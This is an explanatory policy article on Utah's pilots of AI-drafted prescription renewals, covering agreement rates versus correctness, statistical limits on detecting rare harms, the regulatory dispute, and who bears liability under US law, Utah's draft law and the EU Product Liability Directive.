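| Sampling audit | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

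Only the approval stage would count as meaningful review under Utah's draft definition. More companies may soon want to move past that stage. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes two other new pilots, for refills and for pelvic floor therapy plans, and state officials have asked the Medical Licensing Board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

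### Doctronic's first five months

In the first five months, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician examined those cases and usually thought the renewal was fine. In all, 97% of the recommended renewals had the approval of at least one physician.

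The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor because second physicians reviewed only the cases where the first had objected. Suppose they had reviewed every case and objected to 9%, as the first physicians did. Both physicians objected in 3% of cases, so the second would have objected to another 6% that the first had accepted. Both would then have accepted only about 85% of the renewals. The 97% figure applies if one physician's approval is enough, and the 85% figure applies if both must approve.

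On the same assumption, two physicians would agree in about 88% of cases, because both would accept 85% and both would question 3%. This is close to the 91% agreement with the software. The similarity also fits the early data in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, in which reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging for a task on which competent doctors differ.

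The disagreements also seemed mild. Early in the pilot, Doctronic rated the risk in each one on a published scale, and none rated above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. However, outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the software. The Office thinks the safeguards protect typical users and notes that hard stops prevent the software from supplying controlled drugs. The weaknesses would matter more without case-by-case approval, which currently lets a physician stop a prescription obtained by trickery.

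Doctronic's own physicians supplied the agreement figures, so the state has started an independent review. Little evidence exists yet on whether patients benefit, because the Office plans to measure most outcomes in later phases. It has heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories. These advantages are plausible, but most don't depend on removing the physician.

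### Agreement is not correctness

A physician and an AI can agree and both be wrong, especially when they rely on the same information. Doctronic's reviewers judged whether each renewal was appropriate given what the AI had gathered. Suppose 5 of 250 patients have failing kidneys that neither the interview nor the pharmacy records reveal. The AI renews all five prescriptions, the physician approves them, and the agreement rate is 100%.

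Reviewers' agreement with the software would be better evidence if they could see patients' health records. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered barring renewals for patients who would neither share their records nor accept a free video visit. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to do one or the other and note why they decline. A bar could have excluded many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Without one, however, some reviewers will still agree with the software without seeing a relevant test.

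The Office defended its choice partly by arguing that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests. This seems inconsistent with its proposal, in the same memorandum, to require recent test results for three drugs that prevent blood clots and for the diuretic chlorthalidone.

A different weakness of Legion's targets is that they may reward automation bias if they exceed the rate at which physicians agree with each other. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail the 98% test. Legion's patients are meant to be stable and its list of drugs is narrower, so 98% may be realistic. But if physicians reviewing those cases would agree with each other only about 90% of the time, the easiest way to reach 98% is for reviewers to stop objecting.

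With so few cases, luck also affects the result. A program with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing Legion's first test, while one with a true rate of 99% would have about an 11% chance of failing it.

Researchers can compare the software with a carefully established correct answer instead of relying on agreement, as they did for autonomous diabetic eye screening. For prescription renewals, a panel of physicians could examine the full records and recent tests of a few hundred patients, without seeing the AI's decision, and say which prescriptions should continue. This would cost much more per case than ordinary review, but it could reveal mistakes that a reviewer working from the interview would also make.

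### What 1,250 cases can rule out

Suppose 1,250 renewals go through the first two stages and none causes serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% when *p* is above roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

Highest plausible harm rate ≈ 3 ÷ 1,250 = 0.24%

Even with a clean record, serious harm could therefore still occur in about one in 400 renewals. At that rate, a service handling 100,000 renewals a year would seriously harm 240 people. The rate could still be 0.6% if none of Nolla's 500 patients were seriously harmed, and 1.2% if none of the first 250 patients at either of the other companies were.

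Rare harms are likely to escape notice altogether in a pilot of this size.

| True rate of serious harm | Chance of at least one in 250 cases | In 1,250 cases | In 30,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 71% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 12% | 95% |

Even these figures are too favorable to the pilot. During the approval stage, a physician can stop renewals she considers dangerous, so the absence of harm can't be credited to the software alone. Harms also go uncounted unless the company hears about them. A patient who bleeds three weeks after a renewal may go to a hospital that doesn't know Doctronic renewed her prescription, and a physician who later reviews the interview will find no sign of the bleeding.

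If a service handles 4,000 renewals a month and physicians check 10% of them, they will need more than six years to review 30,000. Monthly samples can reveal a large rise in the error rate sooner. If a software update raised the rate to 1%, a sample of 400 would have a 98% chance of including at least one error, although the physician would still have to recognise it.

Physicians don't necessarily have to approve the first 30,000 cases, because the state also needs to compare the software with ordinary renewals, which harm some patients too. If ordinary renewals seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 harmless AI renewals would be good evidence that the software was no worse. Keeping approval for longer can also harm patients if it makes them run out of medicine. The Office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed.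 Expired prescriptions explain only part of this, and faster renewal won't help someone who stops taking a drug because of its side effects.

### The dispute over the pilot

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. They complained that the board had learned of the pilot only after it opened (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that people with medical backgrounds should review such proposals before pilots begin.

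State officials replied the next day that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and prompted many changes. They declined to suspend the pilot because a physician was still approving every renewal, and they invited the board to examine the results. This gave the Utah Department of Commerce a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger. But the board was also worried about what would follow, and physicians' approval of every renewal now is not a reason to let them stop later. The two sides have since formed a joint working group.

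In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals in the later stages until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair to different groups of patients. The College argued that agreement rates alone can't show this, and that evaluators should also look for significant problems the software misses. The example of the five patients with failing kidneys supports this argument.

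The College's demand is hard to meet because a pilot in which physicians approve every case can't directly show what happens when they don't. Doctronic could safely gather some of the evidence by having physicians decide cases before they see the AI's answer. The state could then let a limited number of patients use the software without prior approval and compare their health with that of similar patients whose cases physicians still approved. The patients without prior approval would face a risk whose size was not yet known.

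Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low-risk but warns of "scope creep". In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she says that approving one AI use can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI than anyone first envisioned. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs, including the GLP-1 drugs used for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. The director of the state's AI office can also give written approval for changes to the company's plan after consulting the licensing Division. So far, though, officials have shortened the drug list.

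In *AI Prescribing Medications in Utah*, Eric Bressman (2026), a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the state's approach to regulating these services "a flawed regulatory playbook". TechTarget reports that he wants a common standard for deciding when clinical AI is ready to practise, much as medical licensing protects patients from doctors with uneven training. The pilots support this criticism. Because Utah negotiates with each company separately, Legion has numerical targets to meet while Doctronic, whose drug list includes blood thinners and heart drugs, has none.

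The FDA could set a national standard, but the Associated Press reported that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene. That leaves Utah to judge the software itself. The companies also remain at risk of FDA action, because the signal does not amount to authorisation and a state waiver can't protect them if the agency changes its mind.

### Licensing software as a provider

Supporters of autonomous medical AI want approval that lasts longer than a waiver. The Cicero Institute and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that drafts model bills for state legislators, have proposed bills that would let a state license an AI system as a provider. The failed bills in Idaho and Iowa would have created such licences.

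A licence would let a company plan beyond a 12-month pilot, and every applicant could face the same test. It would also shift the burden of proof to the state, which would usually need grounds to stop a licensed provider, whereas Doctronic's permission ends unless the state extends it. Companies would have a stronger reason to invest in services for places with few doctors, but regulators would find it harder to close a service based on an early suspicion.

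Bressman also favours licensing, so the disagreement is largely about how demanding the test should be. Under one of the State of Utah's ideas, the FDA would evaluate the software's training, the software would complete a "digital residency" under state supervision, and the licensing Division would then enforce standards as it does for doctors. The state is also considering clinical trials and permanent supervision by a physician.

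The comparison with a young doctor is limited because a doctor keeps her experience after residency, while a company can replace its AI model overnight with one that has never been used with patients. A licence would therefore have to cover a particular version of the software, and regulators would have to decide which updates require a new test. A company might leave known faults unfixed if every small correction required another 1,250 reviewed cases, but if no update required a new test, the original results would soon reveal little about the software in use.

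### Ending approval drug by drug

Utah could end case-by-case approval for some drugs before others. Its AI office has proposed stricter checks for some drugs, including apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. Before each refill, the software would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned operations. If the patient reported any of these, the software would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. After that, a physician would review the treatment twice a year, with current test results on file. For a patient who collects 90-day supplies, a physician would review the treatment at roughly every second renewal.

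The Office proposed other limits for prednisone, a steroid that can raise blood sugar and weaken bones. Long-term users would see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that. The software could not renew short courses with a tapering dose.

The state could also require physician approval again for one drug if problems appeared. Doctronic's agreement lets the Office end the pilot or demand a plan to correct a failure, but it sets no error rate at which physicians must resume approving renewals. A rule for each group of drugs would let the state respond to several bad renewals of apixaban without making hay fever patients wait for a physician.

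The amount of evidence required should also differ by drug. After 500 renewals of a hay fever tablet without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could in theory still be as high as 0.6%, but such a rate is unlikely for that drug, and a regulator might reasonably move from approval of every renewal to checking a sample. After 500 renewals of apixaban without serious harm, a rate of 0.6% would be much more plausible. A single count of 250 patients across 191 drugs does not account for this difference.

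## Who is liable when an approved output is wrong?

Suppose a physician approves an AI-drafted renewal of lisinopril for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and the drug makes the patient seriously ill. In the United States, the patient can bring two main kinds of claim. A malpractice claim against the physician succeeds if she fell below the standard of care and her mistake caused the injury. In a product liability claim against the software's maker, the patient has to show that the product was defective, for instance because of a dangerous design or a missing warning.

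A patient harmed by a wrong output can sue the physician who approved it for malpractice, but that approval makes a claim against the maker harder. Makers of prescription drugs and medical devices can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, whom US courts call a "learned intermediary". Courts have also often hesitated to treat software as a product. A contract can protect the maker too. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Sign-off may therefore be worth paying for as a legal defence for the developer, even if it catches few errors.

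That defence may weaken. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. Many states introduced bills on liability for harm caused by AI in the first half of 2026, but none had passed one as of Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026).

### The moral crumple zone

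The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Elish argues that public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to the automation, which had left them little practice at flying by hand and then suddenly gave them control.

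An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had given her the monotonous job of watching a car that usually drove itself and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

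*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Johns Hopkins University researchers found people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls how the technology is used.

The opposing worry is that no individual will be responsible. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) raises this objection to the Cicero Institute's revised model bill, which would let a state license a company to treat patients through AI. The company would name a physician as medical director, but she would not automatically be liable for the AI's outputs. The state could fine the company or withdraw its licence, but there would be no doctor to question about the decision.

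Naming a reviewer answers this objection only if she could have prevented the harm. In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a brief that would assign liability by each party's "authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm". Developers would be liable for what they build, health systems for how they use it, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. By that test, an employer who gives a physician 400 renewals a day should bear much of the blame for those she misreads. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the brief also targets indemnification clauses, which make one party cover another's legal losses.

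In November the AMA, which represents physicians, went further and called for laws to shield them from liability when AI injures patients despite being used as intended. Under a broad shield, physicians would have less reason to read an output carefully before approving it, because they could not lose a lawsuit over it.

### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors might judge a radiologist who disagrees with an AI. For their first study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, they recruited 1,334 US adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. 652 of them read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and the rest read about one who missed a lung cancer.

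According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of a case. The radiologist made the same mistake in all five, and only the information about AI changed. The results below are for the brain bleed and combine the accounts by Brown University and Nonalgorithmic.

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
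|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also found nothing | About 50% |
| The AI also found nothing, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, and participants learned that half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

Participants were considerably more likely to side against the radiologist when the AI had spotted the bleed, unless they knew how often the AI was wrong. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. Bernstein suspects that many people think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". A defence lawyer can correct that impression by citing the AI's error rate, but this will help less if the software rarely raises false alarms.

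The second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, changed how the radiologist worked. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case that 282 adults read online. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating physician wants to give t-PA, but the drug can worsen bleeding, so she first orders a scan to rule out a brain bleed. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleed. The patient is given t-PA, which causes irreversible brain damage.

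In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag. Of the 142 people given this version, 106 (75%) thought he had failed in his duty of care. In the other, he read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Only 74 of 140 people (53%) thought he had failed in that duty, close to the share in the earlier study when there was no AI. With groups this size, the true difference could plausibly be from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

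The extra reading did not help this patient, but participants apparently gave the radiologist credit for forming his own view. A reviewer who records her decision before she opens the AI's draft may therefore gain some legal protection as well as a check on automation bias. Nobody yet knows whether this would help her in court if the AI had missed the problem too.

Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so these percentages don't predict verdicts. Both studies also concern a radiologist who missed something. A physician who approves a wrong prescription has agreed with the AI, so the closest comparison is the version in which the radiologist and the AI both missed the bleed. Agreement in that version lowered the share siding with the patient by about six points, which could be chance. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from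 malpractice liability* covers an older experiment with 2,000 US adults that did ask about treatment. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to give a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think.

Together these findings give reviewers a reason to agree with the AI, or at least to avoid overruling it openly. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) notes that physicians already order extra tests and refer patients to specialists to protect themselves against negligence claims. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with 100 of the AI's flags, and the AI is right about two. If she overrules all of them, two injured patients may sue. If she orders another scan for everyone, she probably avoids both lawsuits, but 98 people have a scan they did not need. The extra scans could be worthwhile for suspected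 brain bleeds, but less so for a faint spot on the lung, where follow-up can lead to a biopsy. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, points out in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of such tests, and everyone shares the cost.

### Liability in Utah's draft law

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wants a rule that holds whoever made the real decision responsible, rather than "whoever is easiest to name", according to its *Policy Work*. The draft law the office posted in November 2026, which also defines meaningful review, is meant to do this in two ways.

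Its first rule protects clinicians. Using AI, or declining to use it, would not in itself breach the standard of care. When a clinician follows a mistaken output, courts would presume that her care was good enough unless something in the system should have alerted her to the mistake. The patient could overturn this presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the mistake. Nonalgorithmic explains that hospitals and developers would not get this protection. A patient could still sue a hospital for choosing the wrong software or failing to monitor it.

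The draft is stricter about systems that act before a clinician reviews the case. Anyone who controls such a system would count as a health care provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. That includes the developer and anyone else with the right or practical ability to run, configure, limit or switch off the software. Nonalgorithmic points out that the wording could cover a hospital that configures the software.

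The kidney patient's case would probably turn out as follows.

| What went wrong | The physician | The hospital and the developer |
|---|---|---|
| She overlooked a kidney test on her screen | Probably loses the presumption | May also be liable if they contributed to the error |
| The system did not show her an existing test | Probably keeps the presumption, unless a reasonable physician would have asked for the test | May be liable for the design or configuration |
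| The software renewed the drug before anyone reviewed it | Has no approval to defend | Whoever controls the system can be sued as a provider |
| She had too little time to judge the case | Uncertain, because a jury must decide what was reasonably detectable | May be treated as controllers, because her review would not count as meaningful |

The last row matters because a hospital could otherwise use a hurried physician as a crumple zone.

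A patient could recover the full amount from any one controller. If a court awards $1 million and the developer is a bankrupt start-up, the hospital may have to pay all of it. This would be a marked change in Utah, which normally limits each defendant's liability to its own share of the fault. Full liability would also give hospitals a strong reason to check a developer's finances and insurance before letting its software act alone.

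However, the presumption covers a clinician who acts on a wrong output, but apparently not one who rejects a correct output. Mock jurors already judged the second clinician more harshly, so the draft could add to the pressure to agree with outputs. Legislators could reduce that pressure by extending the presumption to clinicians who record a reasonable reason for overriding the output.

Utah's draft would bar sandbox agreements from waiving malpractice liability. The Cicero Institute's model legislation is more generous to companies. Its earlier *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) offers a liability safe harbour to sandbox participants that substantially comply with the rules, and the September version caps the damages they owe for non-economic harm such as pain. A cap makes a pilot cheaper to insure, but it leaves the most badly injured patients without full compensation.

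### Makers that accept liability

Some developers accept liability because their product would make little sense without it. Digital Diagnostics, which sells the autonomous eye test LumineticsCore, carries malpractice insurance and accepts responsibility for the test's diagnoses when clinics use it as directed. A primary care doctor buys the test because she can't read retinal images herself, so she can't catch a wrong result. She remains responsible for her own part, such as testing suitable patients and referring those who test positive.

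This is the opposite of the Alabama developer's position because the two companies sell different things. A company that promises a finished diagnosis can't easily claim that the doctor made the decision. So a company that removes sign-off saves the reviewer's fee but may lose its best defence.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes that defence less useful even where a person approves the output. Member states must apply it to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including software accessed online. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant has shown that it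 is likely.

Two other provisions affect sign-off. A maker can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, so a licence that leaves final decisions to doctors would not remove that liability. Someone else's mistake also doesn't reduce what the maker owes that person, even if it contributed to the harm. If defective software proposes a dangerous dose and a physician approves it, the patient can claim full compensation from the maker, which may then try to recover a share from the physician or hospital under national law.

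The patient must still show that the software was defective, and one wrong output does not prove that. Courts will have to settle what counts as a defect in a tool meant for professional review. The maker could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect drafts from such a tool. The patient could reply that defectiveness under the directive also depends on reasonably foreseeable use, which includes hurried approval.

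The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or personal files. It does not cover purely financial loss, so someone denied a loan because of a faulty score must rely on other law, such as the GDPR's right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules. A real human review can help the lender against such a GDPR claim, because the restriction on solely automated decisions then does not apply.

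### What insurers need to know

Suing a start-up achieves little if the company can't pay. Utah asks applicants to its sandbox for their insurance policy, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and the AMA wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate insurance. But a policy may exclude the risk in question. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A clinic therefore has to check whether its malpractice policy covers a physician who approves AI drafts, and whether the developer's policy covers outputs that nobody approved.

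Legal uncertainty makes autonomous prescribing harder to insure. In a *New England Journal of Medicine* commentary, Ravi Parikh, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen ask whether autonomous prescribing could breach federal misbranding law, which requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe (Winship Cancer Institute, *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*). An insurer might contest a claim if a court later found that the service was unlawful.

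Insurers also lack data on how often such services cause harm. Suppose one renewal in 100,000 leads to a successful claim, and the average payment is $400,000. Just to cover the payments, the insurer must collect $4 per renewal, which is all that Doctronic originally charged. If the rate were one in 10,000, it would need $40. A pilot with 1,250 patients can't distinguish these rates, since it would most likely produce no successful claim in either case. Until larger services have run for years, an insurer may reasonably charge more for unreviewed renewals, or insist that a physician keep approving renewals of the most dangerous drugs.
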